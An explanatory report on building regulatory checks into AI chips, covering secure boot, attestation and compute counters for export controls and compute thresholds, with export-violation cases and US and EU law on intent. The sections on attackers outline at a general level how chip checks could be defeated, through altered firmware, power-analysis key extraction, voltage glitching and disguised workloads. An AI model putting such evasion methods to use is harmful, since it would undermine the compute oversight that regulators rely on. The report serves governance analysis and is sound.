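# Building Regulatory Compliance into AI Chips: Preventing Accidental Violations and Making Intent Visible to Regulators

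## What does it mean to build a rule into an AI chip?

A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a feature of a computer chip, its firmware or its enclosure that enforces a rule about how people use the chip, or checks or reports whether they follow it. Current proposals concern the specialised chips that companies use to train and run large artificial-intelligence models. A chip with an HEM might keep a signed count of the computation it has performed, or slow down when its operating licence (a signed, time-limited permission) runs out.

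Related features are already common in consumer electronics. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives several examples. Hardware in the iPhone keeps unauthorised applications off the phone. Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many multiplayer games rely on a small security device in the player's computer to stop cheating. In each case a company uses hardware to enforce its own terms, whereas the proposals would use it to enforce a public rule.

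### The chip and its firmware

A data-centre AI chip, such as Nvidia's H200, is a processor with thousands of small arithmetic units that multiply large tables of numbers in parallel, which is most of the work of training a neural network. Fast memory sits beside the processor, and high-speed links join each chip to its neighbours, often eight to a server. A developer training a leading model connects many thousands of these chips and runs them for weeks or months. The operator, the person or firm running the chips, usually keeps them in its own building or in rented space, so it has physical access to the hardware that would be checking its conduct.

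Firmware is the low-level software that boots and controls the chip. It sets the clock speed, starts the memory and the links, and accepts work from the server's CPU. The chipmaker writes and signs the firmware, and can issue an update that changes how the chip behaves without changing the silicon. This makes firmware attractive to anyone who wants to add a rule to chips that customers already own. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a licensing scheme that could be delivered by firmware update, and estimates that existing chips could support it within a year if they have certain fairly common security features. But firmware is also an obvious target for attack, because an operator who can load their own version can leave the rule out.

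### From power-on to a signed report

Chipmakers use several features to guard against substituted firmware. The details differ between manufacturers, but these features generally work as follows when a chip starts.

It relies on two tools from cryptography. A hash function turns any file into a short number of fixed length. Changing one character of the file changes the number, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same number. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message.

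When the chip powers on, a small security processor starts before the main arithmetic units and runs a short program that the manufacturer permanently fixed in the silicon. The chip also holds a unique private key and a hash of the manufacturer's public key, both written at the factory. The program, the key, the hash and the circuits that protect them make up the root of trust, on which the chip's other security checks depend. Nothing inside the chip checks the root of trust. Anyone who extracts the private key can sign false reports that appear to come from the chip, and anyone who alters the fixed program can start the chip with any firmware they choose.

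The next step is secure boot, in which the fixed program loads the firmware, computes its hash and checks the manufacturer's signature. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs; otherwise start-up stops. The firmware then checks the next layer of software in the same way. Many designs add a version counter that can only go up, which prevents an operator from reinstalling an old release that has a known flaw but still carries a valid signature.

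While the software loads, the chip also keeps a running record of it. For each component *x*, it updates a register *M* by the rule

M(new) = H( M(old) ‖ H(x) )

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Software can add to this register but cannot set it to a chosen value. Two chips that started with the same components in the same order finish with the same *M*, and one altered component gives a different result.

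The chip can then open a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the processor whose code and data the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Cloud customers use these areas today to keep their data private from the company that owns the servers. Under a regulatory scheme, the code inside might count arithmetic operations, and the owner could not edit the count. CNAS points out that an outside party can trust the area's output without the user handing over sensitive data.

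The last step is attestation, in which the chip produces a signed statement about its identity or state that another party can verify. Suppose a regulator wants to know how much computation the chip has done. The regulator sends a fresh random number *n*, and the chip signs a message containing *n*, the register value *M* and the count *c*. The regulator checks the signature against a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches for that chip's key, and compares *M* with the values that approved software produces. Because each request uses a new *n*, an old report can't be reused.

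A valid report shows only that a genuine chip running approved software produced the number *c*. It doesn't show that the approved software is free of bugs, or that nobody has extracted the private key from the chip with laboratory equipment. Key extraction is a serious worry because, as the think tank CNAS acknowledges, makers of commercial versions do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. A cloud customer mostly needs protection from a hosting company with a reputation to lose, whereas a regulator may need protection from the party that physically holds the chip. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms could close the gap with 18 months to four years of technical work, though this estimate comes from advocates of the approach and not from a chipmaker's engineering plan.

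### The rules in question

Export controls and compute thresholds are the two kinds of rule that recur in these proposals, and they make different demands on a chip.

An export control requires a seller to obtain a government licence before sending certain goods to certain places or buyers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, imposed controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them. The regulations classify chips by technical performance under entry 3A090, and computers containing them under entry 4A090. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the destination and on where the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered. Under the 2023 version, licence applications for a group of countries that includes China faced a presumption of denial.

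The export rule has changed repeatedly since 2023. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists major updates in December 2024 and January 2025. In January 2026 the bureau formalised a decision to permit exports of the H200 and comparable chips to China, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). A chip with the 2023 rule fixed in its circuitry would by then have blocked sales the government had decided to allow. Because chips stay in service for years, there is good reason to put export rules in firmware that can be updated.

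A compute threshold is an amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a legal duty applies. A White House executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25.

This rule is awkward for a single chip because the duty depends on the total number of operations across all the chips in a training run, and each chip can count only its own. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second that sustains 40 per cent of it in practice would need nearly 8,000 years to reach 10^26 operations alone, while 50,000 of them together would need about 58 days. An export rule at least applies to chips one at a time, because it depends on whether each chip is where its licence allows it to be.

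### The design goal

The goal examined here is a chip that prevents a careless operator from breaking a rule and keeps records that let a regulator see what the operator did.

A cloud company might move a rack of servers to another country without the licence it needs there because nobody on its logistics team had read the regulation. To prevent this kind of accidental violation, the chips would not resume work at the new site until someone supplied a valid licence. To make the company's intent visible to regulators, they would also hold a signed entry showing when they stopped and what licence, if any, allowed them to start again.

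Some evidence suggests that firms could make mistakes like this. One commenter on the 2022 controls told the Bureau of Industry and Security that many small and medium-sized firms, and even large multinationals, would either not know whether they were complying or would "over-comply" by refusing lawful trade. The bureau rejected the claim that only a handful of experts could understand the controls, but it simplified the calculation that determines whether a chip is covered and added five "red flags" to help companies recognise problem transactions.

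The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's trade body, argued in *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) that the revised rules still hurt "broad and informed compliance" and that reasonable parties could read the licence requirements differently. Its members sell chips abroad and want narrower controls, which is a reason to discount the general complaint somewhat, but its specific questions are harder to dismiss. It asked whether a company's "headquarters" means the place where the company is incorporated or depends on several factors weighed together, and whether moving a chip elsewhere for repair or storage counts as a change in its end use.

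These questions matter for chip design because a chip cannot run an ambiguous rule. Before programmers can write a check for whether a chip has left its authorised place, someone has to decide whether sending it to a repair depot counts as leaving. If the programmers get this wrong, the chip will stop a lawful operator or allow an unlawful transfer and record it as compliant. Building the rule into hardware could spare operators some confusion, but only after the regulator has decided what the rule means or left that decision to the chipmaker.

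Some proposals are meant to prevent deliberate violations as well as careless ones. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), published on computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's website, calls for a compliance processor on the device with "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even by highly sophisticated physical tampering, unless the tampering destroys the device. It also calls for decision-makers to be able to change the rules without new hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which develops the same idea at greater length, adds that outsiders should be able to audit the design and that it should be ready by 2027 to be of most use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) is more relevant to record-keeping. It covers verifiable reporting of how much computation chips have done, how an operator has connected them and where they are.

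A design that only has to stop accidents can be much more modest than the memo's processor, because a careless operator does not take a chip apart. CNAS classifies the settings for such mechanisms as minimally, covertly or openly adversarial, and preventing accidents belongs at the mild end of that scale.

### Two senses of "intent"

Discussions of these devices use "intent" to mean either what a regulator wants a rule to achieve or what the operator, the person or firm running the chip, meant to do.

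The Bureau of Industry and Security says its purpose is to restrict China's ability to obtain technologies that would modernise its military. No sensor on a chip can detect military modernisation, so the regulation uses stand-ins, such as processing performance and destination, and a chip can check only those. A product can meet the limits on these stand-ins and still undermine the regulation's purpose. CSIS recounts that after the October 2022 controls, Nvidia went on supplying Chinese customers with slightly slower chips, which the bureau later judged to have "nearly comparable AI model training capability". A chip programmed with the 2022 performance limits would have classed those products as compliant, which they were under the rule as written.

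An operator's intent has to be inferred from evidence. In export control, regulators already try to infer what people knew or intended from observable facts, such as a chip's transistor count. One of the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 red flags applies to factories that make chips to other firms' designs. It is raised when a factory knows that a design for a customer headquartered in a country such as China has more than 50 billion transistors and incorporates high-bandwidth memory. The Bureau treats this as a sign that the product very likely falls under the controls when it is bound for a restricted destination, unless the factory can show that it does not. The flag does not apply to a factory that lacks the relevant knowledge.

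A chip's records would give a regulator more such facts. A log might show that 5,000 chips ran at an unlicensed site for a month without showing whether the operator was evading the law or had misread the word "headquartered".

### Where the proposal came from

The official prompt came in the October 2023 export rule, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public for "technical solutions" that would keep controlled chips from working together in large enough numbers to train large AI models with dangerous capabilities. The bureau suggested it could exempt chips with such features from the controls. It wanted designs that would be hard to circumvent, and estimates of how long they would take, what they would cost and whether customers would buy them.

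In the bureau's example, a product might contain a group of up to 256 AI chips with fast connections to one another, but communication outside the group would be capped at 1 gigabyte a second in at least one direction. Chips in the group would identify one another by cryptographic signature, using private keys held in a "tamperproof silicon root-of-trust". The cap would limit large-scale training because chips training one model together must keep exchanging updates to it. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes. That takes 0.4 seconds over a link carrying 500 gigabytes a second, and 200 seconds at the capped rate. A customer could still train small and medium-sized models inside the group, but training one model across many groups would be very slow, at least with methods that exchange full updates at every step.

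The original deadline for comments was 18 December 2023. The bureau extended it in a Federal Register notice, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), and the chip industry submitted its comments on 17 January 2024.

Two reports that month developed the idea. RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, published one of them, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues. It was close to a direct reply to the bureau, and its subtitle repeats the bureau's phrase about "developing technical solutions to exempt items" under 3A090 and 4A090 (reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*). The paper discusses two mechanisms for limiting the uses of US-designed chips.

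The CNAS report cited the same question as a sign of official interest. CNAS saw export enforcement as the near-term application and hoped that the same hardware could later verify international agreements on AI training. The report argued against secret monitoring and "back doors", and favoured claims that a chip's user makes openly and another party can check. It also proposed a larger version of the bureau's bargain, in which the Commerce Department would promise chipmakers future access to export markets if they built in specified security features. This would fund the research without public money. That December, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) proposed export licences conditional on such features.

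Stricter export controls make the bargain more attractive to chipmakers. A chipmaker that can sell to China only by adding a security module has a strong commercial reason to add one. The January 2026 decision to permit H200 exports probably weakened that reason for chips of that class, because it gave chipmakers a way to sell to China without building enforcement into the chip.

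## How does an accidental violation differ from a deliberate one?

A violation is accidental when the person did not mean to break the rule, and deliberate when they knew the rule and acted to get around it. Cases can be hard to classify because several people handle a chip between the factory and the data centre, and they often know different things. Some breaches in the chip trade came from a mistake or from confusion over a changed rule. In others, a customer lied to the seller, or the seller took part in the scheme. Wilful blindness, in which a seller suspects the truth and avoids confirming it, falls between being deceived and taking part.

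### Slips and changed rules

In the best-documented accidental violation, GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer based in New York State, sent 74 shipments of silicon wafers to the Chinese company SJ Semiconductor between February 2021 and October 2022. Wafers are the discs that factories cut into chips. SJ Semiconductor was on the Entity List, a US government list of organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted about 5,697 wafers worth $17.1 million.

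SJ Semiconductor packaged and tested chips as a contractor for one of GlobalFoundries' customers. According to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, GlobalFoundries knew that shipments to SJ Semiconductor needed a licence, but a data-entry error kept its screening system from catching them. GlobalFoundries reported the shipments to BIS in April and November 2023. It admitted the violation in its settlement, according to the law firm Linklaters in *Due Diligence in China's Semiconductor Value Chain*, and BIS fined it $500,000 (BIS, 2024).

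No on-chip feature would have stopped these shipments, because chips on an uncut wafer have no power and run no firmware. Even on a finished chip, a check runs only when someone switches the chip on, after an unlicensed export has already taken place. The check can still limit the harm by keeping the chip from being useful at the wrong address. It can do more about operating mistakes, such as a wrong setting that would take a cluster past a permitted size, because the chip is running before the violation occurs.

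Confusion over a changed rule is harder to document because it leaves no evidence comparable to a mistyped record. The most likely example concerns the headquarters test in the 2023 export rule, which requires a licence for sales to a Chinese-owned company even if its premises are in another country, such as Malaysia. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most capable chips, into a different part of the regulations as part of a new worldwide licensing system. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new rule's compliance requirements. Exporters then had to work out whether the headquarters requirement still applied, since it had become part of the new system.

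BIS answered a year later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It said it had received questions about whether the 2023 requirement was still in force, and confirmed that it was. It also let "bona fide operators of data centers" keep using chips they already had until further notice.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that wants stricter controls, described this as an admission in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026). BIS did not admit failure; the think tank inferred it from the timing of the guidance and the relief for existing operators. The think tank also conceded that nobody knows exactly how many chips went through the gap. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, relayed an unofficial claim that the number was in the hundreds of thousands.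 Nobody has shown how many of the sellers honestly misread the rule and how many noticed the gap and used it.

### Deception, wilful blindness and planned evasion

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, says it has not supplied the Chinese technology company Huawei since September 2020, when US restrictions took effect. In October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Press reports traced the dies to orders from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and in January 2025 the US government put Sophgo on the Entity List. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more. TSMC says it was deceived. But a manufacturer has access to the chip's design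 even when the customer lies about who will use it, so it is an open question what TSMC should have noticed.

Most of the claims in the largest server case remain allegations. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. One of them, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founded and was a director of the company that built the servers, which press reports identify as Super Micro Computer. Prosecutors say the men had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 as if for itself. A logistics firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

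The manufacturer had a compliance team to catch this. Prosecutors say the conspirators deceived the team with false documents and thousands of non-working replica servers, which they set out in a rented warehouse for an audit. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, two men allegedly used a hair dryer to peel off serial-number stickers and then put them on the dummies. Requiring a signed reply from the chip would have defeated this trick, because a dummy cannot produce one. The reply would not by itself have shown where the real chips were, since a chip in China could send one over the internet.

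One of the three, the broker Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea does not establish the guilt of the other two men. Liaw pleaded not guilty. The court has postponed his trial to March 2027, according to Rubenfeld's (2026) *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. The third man, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

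Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company* reports that prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which calls itself a victim of the alleged scheme. Fortune (2026) reported that, after an internal investigation, the company dismissed staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policy, and that it has received subpoenas from a grand jury and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Singapore is also investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*. If the allegations are true, the same shipments were a deliberate violation by a director and an accidental one from the compliance officers' point of view, because those terms describe the people involved in a shipment.

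Wilful blindness is less well documented in the AI-chip trade. The recent prosecutions allege active lying, which is easier to prove than a decision not to ask. But the warning signs that a wilfully blind seller ignores are well known. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, draws many of them from the August 2025 case against the owners of ALX Solutions, a California exporter. Prosecutors said that ALX sold to companies with no apparent history of using such chips, named freight forwarders as the final users, and took payment from firms that did not appear on the shipping documents. The guide also advises checking whether a customer's building has enough electricity, cooling and floor space for the servers ordered. A seller who ships 5,000 chips to a site that could power only 500, without asking why, has probably guessed that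 the chips are going elsewhere.

Planned evasion is well documented, and some of it is proven. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty in a case involving $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Prosecutors said his company was a shell that received more than $50 million from sources linked to China and labelled the chips "adapter modules". ALX's owners set up their company 20 days after the licence requirement for its chips began, according to Morrison Foerster. That timing makes an accidental violation seem unlikely.

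Newer cases have not yet reached a verdict. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged attempt to send millions of dollars' worth of chips to China through Thailand. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that federal agents arrested Greg Lui, owner of a California computer company, in October 2026 for allegedly routing more than $300 million worth of servers through Malaysia and Singapore.

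### How the law treats state of mind

Under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, sending a controlled chip abroad without the required licence is a civil violation even if the exporter acted in good faith. A federal appeals court accepted this rule, known as strict liability, for export penalties in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), under an earlier statute. Strict liability is why GlobalFoundries owed a penalty for a clerical error, and why a seller can owe one even if its customer lied to it.

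The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 caps the civil penalty for each violation at $300,000, adjusted for inflation (about $374,000 in 2025), or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Under this cap, GlobalFoundries could have faced a fine of at least $34 million, twice the value of its wafers, but it paid about 1.5 per cent of that. BIS can also take away a company's right to export.

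Part of the reduction was credit for self-disclosure. BIS's penalty guidelines halve the starting figure for a company that reports its own violation, and most companies that do so pay nothing. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, BIS officials have stressed that fines after self-disclosure are unusual. The firm counts GlobalFoundries and the engineering company Exyte among the few exceptions. These exceptions tend to occur where national security is a high priority, as it is with AI chips.

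A disclosure earns the credit only if BIS receives it before the government learns substantially the same information from another source. A chip that reported a breach straight to the regulator could therefore make an honest company lose the credit, whereas one that alerted the operator first would leave the company time to report the breach itself.

Some duties apply only to people with "knowledge" of a circumstance. The regulations define this to include certainty as well as "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. So a seller who deliberately avoids learning where the chips are going has knowledge in the legal sense, even if nobody told them.

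One duty of this kind forbids selling, storing, using or servicing an item while knowing that it was exported illegally. A data-centre operator who bought diverted servers in good faith does not breach it by running them. If the operator learns of the illegal export and keeps running them, that becomes a knowing violation. This helps explain the relief in the May 2026 guidance, which Hogan Lovells, another law firm, reads as covering data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. A chip that displayed a missing-licence warning would give its operator a reason to investigate, making a later claim of ignorance less believable.

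Criminal liability requires wilfulness. Under the 2018 act, a person who wilfully violates the export rules, or conspires to do so, faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun dealing, the Supreme Court held that a defendant acts wilfully if he knows his conduct is unlawful, even if he does not know which law forbids it. Appeals courts have applied similar reasoning to export cases. False labels and dummy servers are most damaging to a defendant in proving wilfulness, because people seldom go to such trouble over a shipment they believe to be legal.

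BIS brings civil cases and the Justice Department brings criminal ones, often in parallel. In July 2025, according to Morrison Foerster, a US supplier of chip-design software resolved both kinds of case with a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures.

The European Union's test falls between these two. Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models who "intentionally or negligently" break their obligations, up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Negligence means failing to take the care that the circumstances called for. Suppose a developer's software undercounts the operations in a training run, so the developer passes 10^25 without telling the Commission. The Commission could fine the developer only if a careful developer would have caught the error. Under US civil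 export law, that question affects only the size of the penalty. A reliable counter on the chip would help a careful developer avoid the error, but it would also make the error harder to excuse if the developer ignored the reading.

### What protection each opponent calls for

The legal distinction depends on what a person knew, but an engineer designing a chip needs to consider what a person will try. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone attempting to defeat a mechanism, including an ordinary company evading a regulation, and describes three settings that differ in how far the adversary will go. In a minimally adversarial setting, operators have little wish to interfere with the chip. In a covertly adversarial setting, they may interfere but want to avoid discovery, for instance because they would lose their supply of chips. In an openly adversarial setting, they will attack the chip even if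 they are discovered.

For operators who fear discovery, CNAS suggests making chips tamper-evident, so that any interference leaves permanent marks, and inspecting them periodically. This does not stop operators who do not care about discovery or who will never let an inspector in. Stopping them requires chips that resist tampering, which are much harder to make.

Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, uses a similar scale in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Ansari reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and sorted their likely attackers into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state actors and states.

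Commercial actors want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties, and Ansari expects them to attack mostly through software. They might load altered firmware where the start-up checks are weak, exploit a bug in the code that validates licences, or rearrange a computation so it no longer looks like AI training. Signed firmware, secure boot and a hardware root of trust can in principle deal with these attacks, and Nvidia's H100 already has versions of all three. But the H100's versions, like other commercial ones, are weak against physical attack.

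A well-resourced group in a country with lax enforcement could go further, using equipment that anyone can buy. An attacker can sometimes work out a chip's secret key by measuring tiny changes in its power use while it performs a cryptographic calculation. A brief, well-timed change in supply voltage can make the chip skip the step that checks its licence. Payment-card makers use defences against such attacks, but these take up space on the chip. One proposal would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the processor, each with about 40,000 transistors. Ansari thinks this would leave little room to spare once designers add the defences, and considers a single hardened enclosure easier to protect.

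States have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wiring and edit its circuits with a focused beam of ions. Ansari argues that even a state could not afford to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. He worries more about a state planting a flaw during design or manufacture, which would appear in every chip of a production run. He recommends making interference by states detectable, using nuclear inspections as a model, and making evasion cost everyone else more than compliance.

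Ansari based his scale on published studies and his own engineering judgement, not on attacks he carried out. Smuggling is hard to place on the scale. Lui's alleged motive was commercial, but prosecutors say his buyers included the Chinese government. A smuggler with no laboratory can sell to someone who has one, so the designer has to plan for whoever ends up with the chip.

None of Ansari's groups includes the operator who makes a mistake. If a technician installs a rack at the wrong site and the chips display a message about a missing licence, the technician will most likely phone the compliance office. A check that a skilled attacker could defeat in an afternoon would work well here, because the technician isn't trying to get around it.

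The check has to survive ordinary maintenance. An engineer who restores old firmware after a crash, swaps a circuit board or resets a clock could accidentally switch off a badly designed check. A version counter would prevent the firmware error. A check against mistakes also needs to be right nearly all the time. If it stops lawful work several times, engineers will look for a way around it and may then bypass it when it is correct.

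### How much of the problem is accidental?

Critics of a modest design can object that mistakes account for a small part of the chips that reach the wrong hands. A June 2025 CNAS study, separate from its earlier report on chip design, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales. Ansari quotes Haydn Belfield, who writes on AI governance, as saying that most assessments find diversion "relatively small and insignificant". That is hard to reconcile with the server case, if prosecutors are right that one group moved $510 million of equipment in a few weeks. By comparison, GlobalFoundries' mistake involved $17.1 million over 20 months.

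These cases probably exaggerate the contrast. Prosecutors choose cases with lies they can prove, and most companies that report their own mistakes receive no penalty, so there is little public record of most accidents. According to one unconfirmed claim, hundreds of thousands of chips went to Chinese-owned firms during the confusion of 2025 and 2026. If that is true, the total would be comparable to the estimate for smuggling, though a seller who took advantage of the confusion was not making a mistake. On present evidence, organised diversion looks like the larger problem by volume, but nobody has measured the number of accidents.

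The value of a weak check depends heavily on what proportion of violations are accidental. Suppose, for illustration, that accidents account for 5 per cent of the chips that end up where they should not be. A check that stops 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest would stop 14 per cent of the total (4.5 per cent plus 9.5 per cent). About two-thirds of that benefit would come from stopping smugglers, whom the check was never designed to stop. If smugglers learned to defeat it, the check would stop only 4.5 per cent of the total.

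Defenders of accident prevention can reply that the count leaves out the people whom smugglers deceive. If a manufacturer's compliance team inspects a warehouse full of replicas and is fooled, the violation is an accident, at least from the team's point of view, and the manufacturer can still be penalised under strict liability. Companies that rent out computing power face the same risk. Under the January 2026 rule on exports to China, some licensed chips carry conditions that restrict remote access by customers with parent companies in countries such as China and Russia, according to Morrison Foerster. A customer who lies about its ownership can therefore put an honest host in breach. If deceived companies like these are counted, accident prevention applies to a large part of organised smuggling.

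This reply is legally sound and fair to sellers, but it weakens the case for a modest design. A deceived seller violates the rules by accident, but the customer who deceived it holds the chip and has every reason to attack the check. Although a cheap, easily defeated feature can protect sellers from their own errors, protecting them from deceptive customers requires one that can withstand a smuggler's attacks.

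## What can a chip measure and prove about its own use?

To turn a legal rule into a check on a chip, someone has to choose a quantity to measure, set a limit on it and decide what evidence will count as proof. The EU's AI Act already sets a limit. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and gives its developer extra duties.

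The total is ambiguous unless the rule's author says whether it includes operations from abandoned runs, operations repeated to save memory, and operations one model uses to write training data for another. Ansari quotes a warning from Stephen Casper and colleagues that such ambiguities "create loopholes". Regulators currently rely on the compute figures developers report, and Ansari found no independent technical means of checking them in the EU, the UK or the US.

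### What is observable

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) list several kinds of evidence an AI chip offers about its work: memory contents, the instructions it receives, network traffic, built-in performance counters and power use. During training, the memory holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a copy of the memory is a sample of the work in progress. The instructions show which mathematical operations the chip is supposed to perform. Power use is a cruder measure, but an operator can't easily fake it without altering the hardware. Petrie and Aarne favour combining several sources, because a cheat would then have to falsify all of them consistently. A regulator would also want an attestation of the firmware version, since altered firmware could make the other readings worthless.

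Establishing which chips are working together is harder. A server's CPU can identify the hardware inside that server, and a network switch can identify the devices plugged into it, but neither can identify every chip in the cluster. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests encrypting all traffic between chips. A chip could then read messages only from chips whose keys it held, so a record of which chips received which keys would show which chips were in the cluster.

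Even the general type of work a chip is doing can be uncertain, because the chips that train language models also run climate simulations. According to Ansari, classifiers using power, network traffic and processor load have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. That result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on work that an operator has disguised.

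No sensor can detect the purpose of a job. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) points out that training a model for public benefit and training one for crime require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Inspecting the data helps only partly. A regulator might learn that a training set contains software exploits, but a network security company and a criminal gang could both want that data.

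A chip also can't identify who ultimately benefits from its work. Its certificate identifies the device, but the customer renting that device may be a shell company. The chip can't determine how a model will be used either, partly because the developer may not have decided by the time training ends. Once someone copies the weights to other machines, the chips that trained the model can't measure how it is used there.

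### Counting to 10^25

A single chip's count is a tiny fraction of the threshold. At 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, a chip that runs for 30 days, or about 2.59 million seconds, performs

0.4 × 10^15 × 2.59 × 10^6 ≈ 1.04 × 10^21 operations.

Dividing 10^25 by this figure gives about 9,600 chip-months, so a developer could reach the threshold with 9,600 chips in one month or 3,200 chips in three. Shavit calculates that a run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations would take one Nvidia H100 115,000 days at full speed, which is also about 9,600 chip-months at 40 per cent of that speed.

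At the end of the month, each chip has counted about 10^21 operations. The count would be the same if the chip had spent the month on hundreds of unrelated small jobs, so it can't show that a training run has exceeded the regulatory threshold. Someone has to combine the chips' records, which requires knowing which chips contributed to the same model.

Adding up all the computation a company's chips performed would usually overstate how much went into training, because most large developers also use their chips for inference, which means running finished models for customers. But if the company divides the total itself, it could cheat. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer that claims to devote 80 per cent of a data centre to inference and 20 per cent to training, when all of it is working on one large training run. A developer could also present successive stages of one run as separate projects.

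Records can also be wrong even when no one falsifies them, because chips can count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, labeled with that number. Chip B performs another 1,000 and sends its result back, labeled 3,000. If chip A adds 3,000 to its own 2,000, it records 5,000 operations, although the two chips performed only 3,000. Chips in a training run exchange results constantly, so this error would soon make the total meaningless.

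### Using the counters that chips already have

The cheapest way to record a chip's use would be to read the counters already on it. According to Ansari, who draws on the 2024 RAND report, Nvidia's H100 keeps totals of its floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and link traffic, and measures its power use. The designers included these counters for debugging.

A program in a trusted execution environment could read the operation counter at regular intervals and have the chip attest to each reading. The regulator would look for missing periods and add up the readings from every chip the developer listed as assigned to the run. The total would be reliable only if that list were accurate.

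These readings show the regulator how many operations each chip performed and when, without revealing the code, data or weights. They are still commercially sensitive, because a competitor could use them to work out how busy a data centre was and perhaps when a new model was in training.

This may be enough to prevent accidents. A developer might plan a run of 8 × 10^24 operations and then extend it twice because the model keeps improving. A warning at 90 per cent of the threshold would give the developer time to stop or prepare its notice to the regulator. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for cloud companies to set similar warnings, based on chip-hours, at fixed fractions of a legal threshold without looking at customers' code or data.

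Cloud companies already collect chip-hours for billing, and Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as currently deployable. An on-chip counter therefore has to offer more than billing records do. It can measure operations instead of hours, and it can cover companies that own their chips and have no cloud provider to keep records on them.

The counters are weak against deliberate cheating because software can reach them through firmware interfaces and their designers did not intend them to resist tampering. Ansari considers them the least secure of the metering designs and would use them mainly for domestic regulation of cooperative companies.

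A related approach records the software as well as the amount of work. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are developing systems in which keys in the server's hardware sign a record of the programs and data used in training. Petrie and Aarne think such records may be secure enough within one country, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them. But a developer could run other software that keeps no such record. Scale was also a problem, because in April 2025 Nvidia's early version of the necessary protection covered only one server at a time, and 9,600 chips would fill 1,200 eight-chip servers.

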